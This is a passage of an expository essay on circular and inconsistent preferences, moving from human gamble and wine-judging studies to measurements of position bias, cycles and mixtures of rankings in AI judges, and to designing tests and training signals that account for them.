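Ranyard and colleagues also analysed four later experiments with the same gambles. Across the five studies, a model that breaks the limits for a mixture best described 18 of the 116 people, or 27 (23%) on the Bayesian analysis. But 26 of the 116 provided no usable data, mostly because researchers had screened them out. Excluding these 26 raises the Bayesian share to 30%, which is probably too high because two of the studies kept only people whose early choices looked circular.

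Some people do seem more prone to the pattern than others. In four of the studies, Ranyard and colleagues used a person's choices in one part of the experiment to predict whether majority cycles would appear in another. Cycles appeared for 19 of the 29 people predicted to have them, and for only 4 of the 31 others with data. Random errors would not produce that difference, although a stable mixture of rankings could.

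The evidence suggests that most people have transitive preferences among gambles most of the time, but that a minority have truly circular preferences among gambles designed to produce them. The size of this minority depends on both the gambles and the test. It was 1% in Birnbaum and Gutierrez's study, while in Birnbaum's later study about a third of people had circular preferences at least part of the time.

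### Cycles in matters of taste

Almost all this evidence comes from gambles, which differ in a few quantities that people can compare one at a time. A painting has no separate figures for its colour and composition. The attraction effect appeared mostly when researchers described products by numbers, and circular preferences might also depend on numerical descriptions.

*Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* (Yu, Dana and Kable, 2022) provides a rare comparison of choices among artworks, chocolate bars and gambles. Of the 43 participants, 13 had damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, which is involved in judging value, 10 had damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe and 20 were healthy. Each person chose among five artworks, five brands of chocolate bar and five gambles, seeing every pair 15 times. Five people failed the mixture test for the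 gambles, one failed it for the chocolate and none failed it for the artworks.

This suggests that cycles are rarer in taste than in gambling, but Birnbaum's objection applies here too. The researchers had chosen the artworks to be similar in appeal, and people who hardly care which picture they choose will pass the test easily. One participant's percentages for the artworks all lay between 53% and 73%, not far from the 50% expected from random choice. The designers in the TASTE study produced no individual cycles either, though their software may have prevented them.

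### Experts who disagree with themselves

A simpler test is to give a judge the same thing more than once. In 2008, Robert Hodgson published a study of judges at a large American wine competition, who tasted about 30 wines in a sitting without knowing that three came from the same bottle. Only about one judge in ten kept all three scores within a single medal category. Another one in ten sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold.

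Hodgson relied only on the fact that the glasses held the same wine, so he did not have to assume that wine quality is transitive, or even that one wine can be better than another. The judges have some excuse, because a glass may taste different after a sweeter wine or at the end of a long morning. But a medal is supposed to describe the wine, and these effects give a buyer no reason to prefer a glass that won gold to a glass of the same wine that won bronze.

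Such a judge could pass the mixture test easily. If her ranking changes from glass to glass, each verdict may agree with some transitive ranking, while the medal depends on when she tasted the wine. By contrast, a judge with a stable circular preference will give the same verdict on any two wines tomorrow, but she cannot rank three of them from best to worst.

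## What contradictions in AI judges come from

A tester can check an AI judge by showing it the same two answers again in the opposite order, much as the wine competition poured the same wine three times. If the verdict changes, the subject matter can't justify the change, because coming first does not make an answer better. One possible cause is position bias, a tendency to favour an item because of where it appears in the question.

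Position bias can produce a cycle even when a judge has no preference among the answers. Suppose a judge always picks the answer it sees first. If the tester shows A before B, B before C and C before A, the verdicts form a cycle. Showing A before C instead would produce a ranking, but it too would reflect only the order of presentation. If the order is random for each pair, this judge produces a cycle one time in four, the same rate as choosing by coin flip. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results gives three ties.

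### An early measurement

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked for cycles in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which one AI model judges other models' answers to 805 instructions. The judges were GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both now several generations old. For each instruction, the judge compared answers from three models in pairs. It saw each pair twice in each order. The researchers averaged the probabilities it gave to each answer and counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

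They did this for four trios of models, chosen for the gaps in ability between the best, middle and worst. The table gives the share of instructions on which the judge contradicted itself, with the tie band and without it:

| Gaps in the trio | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both large | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
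| Large, then small | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Small, then large | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Both small | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

GPT-4-Turbo contradicted itself most often when the three models it was judging were about equally good. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern when they extended the analysis to every trio among 20 models.

Most of the contradictions in the "with ties" columns are not cycles. They include cases where A beats B and B beats C, but A only ties with C. Even a judge that follows a single scale perfectly can produce contradictions that aren't cycles. If answers A, B and C have Bradley–Terry scores of 0.16, 0.08 and 0, the judge prefers A to B with probability 0.52, B to C with probability 0.52, and A to C with probability 0.54. The tie band turns these probabilities into two ties and a win, which counts as a contradiction.

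Without the band, the rates fall below 3% for both judges, and GPT-3.5-Turbo has fewer cycles than GPT-4-Turbo in two of the four trios. GPT-3.5-Turbo was still a poor judge, since swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of its three verdicts on more than 96% of instructions. Xu and colleagues suggest that once averaging had cancelled the effect of order, other fixed biases decided its verdicts, such as a preference for longer answers, which produces no cycles when applied consistently.

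### What remains without position bias

GPT-4-Turbo gave the same three verdicts when the order of the answers changed on 217 of the 805 instructions for the closely matched trio. One of those 217 contained a contradiction, compared with 67 of the other 588 (11%). Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is a major cause but not the only one, and that the model's hidden criteria sometimes work like rock-paper-scissors when answers are similar.

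One case in 217 is weak evidence of a rock-paper-scissors pattern. The comparison also exaggerates the role of position bias. When one answer is clearly better, the verdict tends to stay the same after the answers swap positions, and cycles are rare. Closely matched answers could cause both the order effects and the contradictions.

Xu and colleagues also varied the instructions to the judge, again using the closely matched trio:

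| Instructions to GPT-4-Turbo | All three verdicts survive the swap | Contradictions, with tie band | Contradictions, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Answer directly, using a checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Reason step by step | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Reason, ties allowed | 210 | 144 | 92 |
| Reason with a checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 |
| Reason with a checklist, ties allowed | 181 | 193 | 139 |

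Reasoning made the verdicts depend less on the order of the options but more than doubled the contradictions. The number rose further when the judge also had a checklist. Xu and colleagues suspect that reasoning brings out the model's own criteria, which may conflict with those on the list. A simpler possible explanation is that the model writes new reasoning for each comparison and may emphasise something different each time, which would add variation unrelated to position. This would also explain the increase without a checklist.

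They also report that allowing ties increases contradictions. Both counts rise when the judge has a checklist, but without one, the count with the tie band falls slightly, from 153 to 144, while the other doubles. More contradictions don't necessarily mean worse judging here, because a judge that can say "tie" may do so for two close pairs and still see a difference between the items furthest apart, as the careful juror did with the ballad and the two versions of the sonnet.

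### Favouring a position and being undecided

Newer judges still change their verdicts when the order of the answers changes. In the SAGE test, Feng and colleagues gave 13 judges easier pairs of answers, which came from models of very different ability, and harder pairs, which came from a single model. The judges gave inconsistent verdicts on 7% to 28% of the easier pairs and 25% to 57% of the harder ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate on both.

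*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured position bias in 21 judges as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the answer in a given position. Gemini 2.5 Pro again had the least bias, at 0.2 percentage points, and the small model Qwen 3 8B had the most, at 19.2 points. A model can have almost no bias by this measure and still change its verdict on a quarter of hard pairs, if it switches towards the first answer about as often as towards the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reversals therefore look more like indecision between similar answers than a bias towards one position.

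*Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes a way to separate the two causes. Suppose a judge ignores position and picks answer A with probability p each time. Its two verdicts will disagree with probability

2p(1 − p)

which is never more than one half. Now suppose it ignores the answers and picks whichever comes first with probability q. Its verdicts will disagree whenever it picks the same position twice, which has probability

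q² + (1 − q)²

This is never less than one half. A judge that reverses itself on well over half of pairs must therefore be responding to position. In that study, a judge from Google's Gemma family chose the first option an estimated 88% of the time, which corresponds to reversals on about 79% of pairs. The Llama and Qwen judges reversed themselves on less than half of pairs, so either cause could explain their reversals.

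SAGE allows ties, which raises the limit on inconsistent verdicts for a judge that ignores position from one half of pairs to two-thirds. Llama 3 8B, a small, older model, was inconsistent on 76% of pairs in a preliminary sample, so position must have influenced its verdicts.

The favoured position varies between models. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined comparisons of summaries in which the verdict depended on order. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these cases and whichever came first in only one. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 68 and 38. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in any of the 2026 language-model judges it tested, but found it in every "typed decision model", a cheaper and faster alternative. The newest language models may have largely stopped favouring a position, but they could still give inconsistent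 verdicts on close pairs.

### How much is really circular

SAGE measures ranking violations by counting the verdicts that would have to change to fit a ranking. Its results suggest that most contradictions are reversals on a single pair. A ranking gives the same result whichever order a pair is presented in, so every pair with inconsistent verdicts needs at least one change.

On the harder questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs, or 3.75 of the 15 pairs per question. Removing all its contradictions would take an average of 4.08 verdict changes per question, and those pairs account for 3.75 of them. For all 13 judges, order effects account for at least 89% of the contradictions on these questions. The rest, including any cycles, amount to less than one of the 30 verdicts a judge gives per question.

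This weakens the suggestion by Feng and colleagues that a judge's standard shifts from one pair of answers to the next, because such a shift cannot explain why a verdict changes when the pair stays the same. Writing down criteria beforehand did reduce the inconsistency, but perhaps by making the judge more decisive about each pair. Feng and colleagues also found that one model, gpt-oss-120b, became more consistent as it reasoned for longer. This is compatible with the increase in contradictions that Xu and colleagues saw, because SAGE mostly measures order effects, which reasoning reduced in both studies.

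Brocai and Becker reached a similar conclusion about the six models they tested on school texts. The share of intransitive triads correlated with order inconsistency at 0.93, so they regard the two as largely measuring the same indecision. Most of the order effects occurred on close pairs.

Feng and colleagues had people judge a sample of their questions, with different people judging each order. The verdicts in the two orders disagreed on 14.5% of the easier pairs and 33.2% of the harder ones. These figures measure how often people disagree with each other, whereas the AI figures measure how often a model disagrees with itself. Three of the 13 AI judges had a lower disagreement rate than the people did on the harder pairs.

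### Cycles in particular documents

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four AI judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents, which gives 56 groups of three summaries per document. Depending on the judge and the criterion, between 0.8% and 4.1% of these groups formed cycles, yet between 33% and 67% of documents had at least one. They warn that the average makes a judge look more reliable than it is on many individual documents.

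Part of that contrast is arithmetic, because a rate of 0.8% means about 0.45 cycles per document. If cycles fell at random, about 36% of documents would have at least one. Llama 3.1 70B, the judge with that rate, had them in 33%. Mistral Small 3.1's cycles were more concentrated when it judged coherence. At its rate of 4.1%, randomly distributed cycles would appear in about 90% of documents, but only half had any. One document had 17 of a possible 20 cycles, more than the 14 that random verdicts would produce on average. Some clustering is normal, though, because one odd verdict among eight summaries can create six cycles.

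Cycles affected more documents when the judges compared summaries for fluency (53% to 67%) than for coherence (33% to 50%). Nearly all the summaries were fluent, so the fluency comparisons were close too. The judges compared each pair three times, so the two summaries could not have appeared first equally often. Position bias could therefore have created some of the cycles, or hidden some if the summaries always appeared in the same sequence.

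Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, report higher rates of cycles for judges of long answers to questions: 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They count only triples in which the third verdict could complete a cycle. For example, they include a triple if the judge prefers A to B and B to C, because preferring C to A would complete a cycle. If the judge prefers B to both A and C, no third verdict can produce a cycle, so they leave the triple out.

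This filter removes many consistent triples and no cycles. If the labels A, B and C are arbitrary, B is in the middle of a consistent ranking one time in three, so only a third of consistent triples remain. Correcting for this gives cycle rates of about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7%. As Pokharel and colleagues point out, studies of AI judges measure intransitivity in several different ways, and their headline figures can be hard to compare:

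| Study and measure | Rate | Rate from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, without the tie band | 0.2–2.9% | 25% |
| Gupta and Kumar, all triples | 0.8–4.1% | 25% |
| Jahan and colleagues, as reported | 4.7–15.3% | 50% |
| Jahan and colleagues, corrected to all triples | 1.6–5.7% | 25% |

Jahan and colleagues tested three AI judges, one of which had about three times the cycle rate of another. Yet all three agreed with human preferences almost equally often, between 68% and 69% of the time.

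### Several rankings in one model

Indecision may not explain all of a model's contradictions. Aviral Chawla, William Thompson and Jean-Gabriel Young argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that contradictions can come from several coherent rankings, much as raters who are each consistent can produce a majority cycle as a panel. They call this a "parliament of thoughts", but claim only that models behave as if they had several rankings, not that the rankings exist inside the models.

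They gave seven open-weight models four tasks, each with 50 items:

- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a runaway car should hit
- which of two American cities has more people
- which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life

Each model compared every pair many times, with four wordings of the instructions and both orders.

Chawla and colleagues first tested whether one score per item could explain the models' answers. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If each item has one score and the noise is the same for all items, the model should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The researchers measured how far the answers fell below this minimum, then compared the result with 1,000 simulated datasets in which every choice was based on one score per item.

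For every model and task, the shortfall was greater than a single scale would produce, even within one wording and one order. Measured this way, the typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. With so many comparisons, even a tiny excess can be statistically significant.

The labels may also cause contradictions. In the published procedure, the program labels the two items in a pair with random letters and keeps those letters for every question about that pair. If a model is biased toward some letters, the bias would push its answers on that pair in the same direction every time. The result would look like a contradiction that no single scale could explain, and holding the wording and order fixed would not remove it. Chawla and colleagues did not repeat the test with fixed labels.

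They then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings to each model's answers. The table shows the effective number of rankings, which is 1 if one ranking explains everything and 2 if two are equally important:

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
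| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |

An asterisk marks a fit that did not settle on a reliable estimate. The figures near 5 are also uncertain because, in simulated data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five.

A mixture of rankings has more adjustable parts than a single ranking, so it will usually fit the same data better. Chawla and colleagues therefore hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture usually predicted at least as well as a single ranking. Its advantage was largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent for city populations and jokes. This is their best evidence that a model has several rankings, because a bias toward certain letters on some pairs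 would not help predict the answers on others. It does not prove it, however, since a single rule that compares people by age, profession and sex, one feature at a time, could produce similar patterns.

### Moral choices, one question at a time

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found little sign of such mixtures. They tested five models on seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty and care for others' physical wellbeing. Each question described two wrongs and asked which was worse. One paired a boy throwing rocks at cows with a former American general saying that he would never buy an American product. The researchers tested all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total.

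They did not ask the same question repeatedly. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word or symbol, and they read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" at the start of the answer. They then applied three tests to each set:

| Test | Sets that passed |
|---|---|
| One ranking gets at least 50% on every pair | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| One ranking gets at least 90% on every pair | 8 of 60 (13%) |
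| Some mixture of rankings gives exactly these probabilities | 13 of 60 (22%) |

GPT-5.2 did best, passing the 50% test on ten of its twelve sets and the 90% test on six. No model passed the mixture test on more than five sets, and Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash never passed it.

Random verdicts on 21 pairs would form a ranking only 0.24% of the time, so 60% is far from chance. But reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. At the fifth level of severity, Llama 4 Maverick ranked sanctity worst and loyalty least bad in one order, and swapped the two in the other. Of its 21 verdicts, 20 reversed, yet both sets were transitive.

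Position bias could explain this. If the questions always listed the principles in the same order, a model that favours whichever situation comes first would rank them in that order, and reversing the order would reverse the ranking. In that case, passing the 50% test would not be evidence that the model ranks moral values.

### Why the two studies differ

Part of the disagreement is about what each study tested. Take the professor who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%:

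| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Wasson and colleagues: one ranking wins every pair at least half the time | Passes, with the ranking A, B, C |
| Chawla and colleagues: one scale with similar noise for every item | Fails, because 70% is less than 90% |
| Wasson and colleagues: a mixture of rankings | Fails, because 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 is more than 2 |

The same answers thus count as one ranking in one study and as evidence against a single scale in the other. Answers that fail the single-scale test may not fit a mixture of transitive rankings either, since no such mixture can produce the professor's answers. Each ranking in Chawla and colleagues' model allows for noise, but the model is still such a mixture and has the same limits.

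The mixture test was also stricter than the same test for people. An experimenter who asks a person the same question 20 times expects some random error, and counts a failure only when chance is an unlikely explanation. Wasson and colleagues had exact probabilities, so they counted any excess beyond rounding error as a failure. Some of the 47 sets that failed may have exceeded the limit by very little.

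The two studies also differed in which models they used and how those models answered. Wasson and colleagues had to switch off reasoning because they needed the probabilities of the model's first symbol. Several of the models in the other study reasoned before answering. A model that stresses a victim's age in one chain of reasoning and their profession in another might behave as if it had two rankings, and the first-symbol probabilities would not reveal this. But reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen 2.5 14B answered without it and its answers about half-lives still required the equivalent of 4.5 rankings.

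### Whether pooling creates the mixture

Chawla and colleagues' main analysis combined answers from all four wordings and both orders. Pooling answers this way can make them look like a mixture of rankings even if none of the separate sets do.

Suppose that under one wording a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 0.9 each. These probabilities sum to 2.7, but a mixture of transitive rankings can only give a sum between 1 and 2. Under another wording the model has the opposite cycle, so each probability is 0.1 and the sum is 0.3, which is also outside that range. Averaging the two wordings gives 0.5 for every pair and a sum of 1.5, so the pooled answers fit a mixture even though the model was circular under both wordings.

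Pooling two sets of answers can produce a fit to the mixture model that neither set had alone, but it cannot remove a fit that both had. If each set comes from a mixture of rankings, their average comes from the two mixtures combined, which is also a mixture of rankings.

Wasson and colleagues saw the effect in their data. When they averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the mixture test and the 50% test. All four ranked physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad, as most people did in an earlier study. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the mixture test on its averaged answers after failing it on all 12 separate sets. For three of the four models, the averaged ranking matched none of those from the separate sets. GPT-5.2's matched its ranking at the fourth level of severity.

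Chawla and colleagues partly guarded against this problem by repeating the single-scale test within each wording and order, which showed that pooling did not create all the contradictions. But the numbers of rankings in their table come from the pooled answers, so some of those rankings may reflect a wording or an order instead of a set of values. The two studies are compatible if a single scale and a mixture each often fail under fixed conditions, and the mixture fits better once the conditions are pooled.

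Fitting the mixture separately for each wording and order would show how many of the rankings persist across them. Another check would be to have the model compare three items in one conversation, or rank them in one answer. In the existing data, the model gave each answer separately, so nobody has seen it apply one of its supposed rankings to a whole set of items.

### Several rankings on questions of fact

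Even if the rankings are real, they do not necessarily express different values. Averaged over the seven models, the effective number of rankings was 2.0 for jokes, 2.3 for city populations, 2.4 for half-lives and 2.8 for moral dilemmas. The models showed slightly less plurality when judging which joke was funnier than when judging which city was larger, even though the question about cities has a correct answer.

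The extra rankings of cities contain mistakes about particular places. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it 41st in its main ranking but third, almost level with New York, in two others that together accounted for 41% of its answers. Qwen 2.5 14B made similar mistakes with Louisville. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. They attribute the multiple rankings of moral dilemmas and jokes to different values, but the statistical pattern is the same. They know the city rankings are confused because they can look up the populations.

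For moral dilemmas, human answers were also available, and they too fitted a mixture of rankings. One, which accounted for 59% of the answers, favoured children and pregnant women. Another, which accounted for 26%, favoured doctors and executives over them. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking that resembled the more common human one. Gemma 3 12B had two main rankings that resembled neither, and one of them spared pregnant women but sacrificed babies in pushchairs.

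Each of Gemma 3 12B's rankings is perfectly transitive, but it is hard to think of a moral outlook that would put pregnant women and babies at opposite ends. A model's rankings of jokes could be just as arbitrary. It might place a joke near the top when it recognises the pun and near the bottom when it doesn't. The mixture would then contain two tastes in humour, although the model has only one and sometimes fails to understand the joke.

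## Designing tests and training signals for evaluative questions

A judge who misses a pun and a judge with two tastes in humour can give the same cyclic verdicts, so a tester needs to ask further questions to tell them apart. The answers also matter for training an AI model on those verdicts, because the right way to handle a cycle depends on what caused it.

### A test with three short stories

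Suppose a magazine wants to know whether it can rely on a judge, who may be a person or an AI model, to choose between short stories. The tester picks three stories of similar quality, A, B and C, and prepares a fourth, A+, which is story A with a hole in the plot repaired and nothing else changed. The test has six parts:

1. Ask which story in each pair is better, several times, with enough in between that the judge cannot copy her earlier answer. An AI judge can start a new conversation each time.
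2. Swap the order of the stories and the labels attached to them.
3. Ask separately which story has the better plot, the better prose and the better characters.
4. Ask whether A or A+ is better.
5. Ask about the same pairs with other stories on show.
6. If there are several judges, record each one's answers separately.

Each pair can be shown in two orders and labelled in two ways, which makes four arrangements. If the judge sees each arrangement five times, she gives 20 verdicts per pair. Suppose she picks A over B 18 times, B over C 17 times and C over A 17 times, and the arrangement makes no difference. Her shares of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.85 add up to 2.6, well above the limit of 2 for a mixture of rankings, so a ranking that changes from day to day is an unlikely explanation.

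The table sets out the contradictions that the test can uncover.

| Contradiction | Possible excuse | What would support the excuse |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict changes on repetition | The stories are close, or cannot be ranked | She still picks A+ over A nearly every time |
| The verdict changes with the order or labels | She is undecided | Her changes favour no position or label |
| Overall verdicts form a cycle | Different criteria decide different pairs | Her verdicts on each criterion form a ranking, and together they predict new overall verdicts |
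| A story wins overall but loses on every criterion | The list leaves out a criterion | She names it, and it predicts new verdicts |
| She picks A over A+ | The repair spoiled something else | She repeatedly rates A higher on some criterion |
| A new story reverses her verdict on A and B | It taught her something about A or B | The new verdict survives when the story is gone |
| A panel's majority verdicts form a cycle | The members disagree | Each member's own verdicts form a ranking |

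The tester can also vary how the stories are presented. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports a test of AI judges on pairs of answers with the same substance, one of which displayed citations. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for a Claude model and 47.2% for a DeepSeek model. For short stories, a note that the author has won a prize could have a similar effect. Even if prizes are evidence of quality, a judge who has both stories in front of her should not let the note decide her verdict. The tester can check whether it does by moving the note to the other story and seeing if the verdict reverses.

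### Verdicts on each criterion

The judge can defend her cycle in the same way as the reader of the three poems if her separate verdicts rank the stories A, B, C on plot; B, C, A on prose; and C, A, B on characters. The defence fails if her verdicts on plot alone also put A over B, B over C and C over A, and her verdicts on prose and characters do the same. These separate verdicts would be as circular as the overall verdicts they are meant to explain, and would probably just repeat them.

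Psychologists call this kind of echo a halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* has AI judges assess one criterion at a time to avoid it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the effect in 12 AI judges of school essays. It calculated how strongly each judge's marks on different traits were still correlated after accounting for the essay's quality and the judge's severity. The correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. One group of trained human raters showed almost no halo effect, but another showed about as much as the average AI judge. So even when a tester asks only about a story's prose, the judge's opinion of the whole story may affect the answer.

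Repetition matters here too. When *JudgeProfile* counted only stable verdicts, all 171 pairs of AI judges agreed more about particular attributes than about which answer was better overall. On a single reading, average agreement was nearly the same, at 76.5% on attributes and 76.7% overall.

Criteria that explain the old verdicts should also predict new ones. Suppose the tester adds a story, D, and the judge places it as follows:

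| Criterion | Original ranking | Ranking with D |
|---|---|---|
| Plot | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| Prose | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| Characters | C, A, B | C, D, A, B |

If she prefers whichever story wins on more criteria, she should pick D over A, B over D, and D over C. Someone guessing would get all three right one time in eight, so the tester needs more new stories. Comparing four new stories with A, B and C gives twelve predictions, and someone guessing would get at least eleven right about 0.3% of the time. The new stories should be about as good as the original three, since anyone can predict that a very bad story will lose.

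### Changing the other stories on offer

So far the judge has compared the stories two at a time. The tester should repeat the questions with all three stories in view, because only a cycle that persists then contradicts transitivity in Handfield's sense.

Next, the tester shows D while the judge compares A and B. Suppose her verdict switches from A to B, and she says that seeing D made her realize A's ending was borrowed. A person would still know this after D is removed, so her new verdict should last. An AI judge with no memory between trials would not, but the tester can tell it that A's ending is borrowed without showing it D. If that information alone changes the verdict, the judge's explanation is supported. If the verdict changes only when D is present, the cause is more likely to be something like the attraction effect.

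The tester also needs to know how often verdicts change when nothing has been added. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) compared the effect of extra options with the variation between identical runs. The model sorted customers' messages to a bank into categories. An extra category changed its first choice on 5% to 6% of messages, or 15% if the new category was a near-copy of an existing one. On hard-to-place messages, the figures were 14% to 16% and 31%. Unlike in the attraction effect, an option resembling the wrong answer took probability away from that answer and so helped the right one.

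Averaging over many sets of stories can create an apparent effect of the menu. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) asked whether adding a second model from the same lab changed the odds between the first model and an outsider. Suppose there are two writing tasks, and on each one a judge chooses stories in fixed proportions:

| Task | First model | Its sibling | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime story | 3 | 3 | 1 |
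| Love story | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Without the sibling, the outsider wins a quarter of the crime comparisons and three-quarters of the love comparisons, so it and the first model each win half overall. With the sibling present, the outsider wins 37% overall and the first model 31%. The overall odds now favour the outsider over the first model, although the odds within each task haven't changed. In the study, the effect shrank when the researchers compared similar cases, but two of the four AI judges still showed a smaller effect.

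If several AI judges take the test and all produce the same cycle, a shared bias may well be the cause. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine AI judges overlapped so much that the panel was worth only about two independent votes. Nine identical cycles from such a panel are much weaker evidence about the stories than nine from people who judged independently.

### A judge who can explain anything

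Every excuse in the table makes the test easier to pass, and a judge who may choose her excuse afterwards will always pass. Filipović's recipe for splitting options does this for pleas of context, and an equally general recipe works for criteria. For each verdict, X over Y, the judge claims two criteria:

- one ranks X first, Y second, and then the other stories in some order
- one ranks the other stories in the reverse order, and then X and Y

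For each verdict that story X is better than story Y, the judge has two criteria that both favour X over Y and disagree about every other pair. When she adds up all her criteria, the disagreements cancel out and only the verdicts she wanted to explain remain. David McGarvey published this construction in 1953, with voters in place of criteria. Five stories form ten pairs and so need twenty criteria, which would look suspicious, but a single cycle of three stories needs only three.

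Suppose a judge tosses a coin for each of those ten pairs. Her verdicts will form a ranking 12% of the time, so a test of transitivity alone will catch her in 88% of cases. If she can make up criteria afterwards, nothing will catch her. But if she has to commit to three criteria, rank the stories on each, and let the majority of criteria decide each pair, her coin tosses will match all ten verdicts this implies about once in a thousand tries. A judge who commits to her criteria beforehand therefore faces a stricter test than one whose verdicts only have to be transitive.

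### Stating the excuse beforehand

Whoever writes the criteria should not yet know the verdicts. *Open Rubric System* (2026) makes this point about training AI models. Some methods derive criteria from pairs of answers in which the preferred one is already marked, so the criteria can end up favoring that answer. The system instead derives criteria from the differences between two answers, without using that pair's preference label. A tester could likewise ask the judge to describe how two stories differ before asking which is better. Writing criteria first may change the verdicts, as it did in the SAGE test, so the tester should also collect verdicts made without criteria.

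A second person should then use the judge's explanation to predict her verdicts on new stories. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested this with AI models' explanations of their own answers. In one part, GPT-4.1 predicted the models' answers to altered questions, with the option of declining to guess. Seeing an explanation raised the share of questions it predicted correctly by between 11 and 17 percentage points, depending on the type of question, but nearly all the gain came from guessing more often. When it did guess, its accuracy changed by between −1.7 and +3.5 points.

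Fluency is a poor guide to an explanation's value. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that having a model rewrite explanations more fluently did not necessarily help with prediction, and that pointing to the sentence that had most influenced an answer was more useful.

GPT-OSS 20B, one of the models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave cyclic answers when asked whom a runaway car should hit. It chose to hit a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Profession may have decided the first choice, sex the second and age the third. If so, replacing the old woman with an old man should remove the reason for hitting the executive. If the model still chooses the executive, sex was not the reason. The model must also give the same reason when asked again, since different reasons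 for the same choice, such as sex one time and age another, would be excuses.

An excuse can pass all these checks and still be bad. "I always choose the first story" is easy to state beforehand, predicts new verdicts perfectly and holds on repetition. The mixtures of rankings that fitted AI models' answers also predicted unseen comparisons of isotopes' half-lives, where the extra rankings could only be mistakes. Successful prediction shows that a contradiction is systematic, but the magazine still has to decide for itself whether the reason is relevant to a story's quality.

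### What a single score does with a cycle

Suppose a developer trains a model on people's verdicts, and people prefer story A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. A Bradley–Terry model gives the stories scores a, b and c. The best-fitting scores make each story's predicted number of wins equal its actual number.

Story A wins two-thirds of its comparisons with B and one-third of those with C. If people compare each pair once, A gets 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 win on average, and so do B and C. Equal scores match this average, since they predict 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 win for each story. If the scores differed, the model would predict more than one win for the highest-scoring story. The three scores must therefore be equal, and the model predicts one-half for every pair.

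It would give the same scores if everyone had chosen by tossing a coin. The developer can't tell from the scores that people had clear preferences on all three pairs, and training on them would not favour any of the stories.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that scores can reproduce a group's majority verdicts if and only if those verdicts contain no cycle. They also prove that if at least three raters draw their rankings at random from a distribution that gives every ranking some chance, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows.

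### Filtering cycles out

One remedy is to delete contradictory verdicts before training. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, did this for a small AI judge that learns from a larger one. The larger model, Qwen2.5-Max, compared answers from 14 models in pairs and in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the order changed the verdict. The filter has three steps:

1. Find each group of answers in which a chain of wins and ties leads from any answer to any other and back.
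2. Within the group, rank the answers by their number of wins, counting a tie as a win for both. Answers with the same number are level.
3. Delete every verdict that disagrees with the new ranking.

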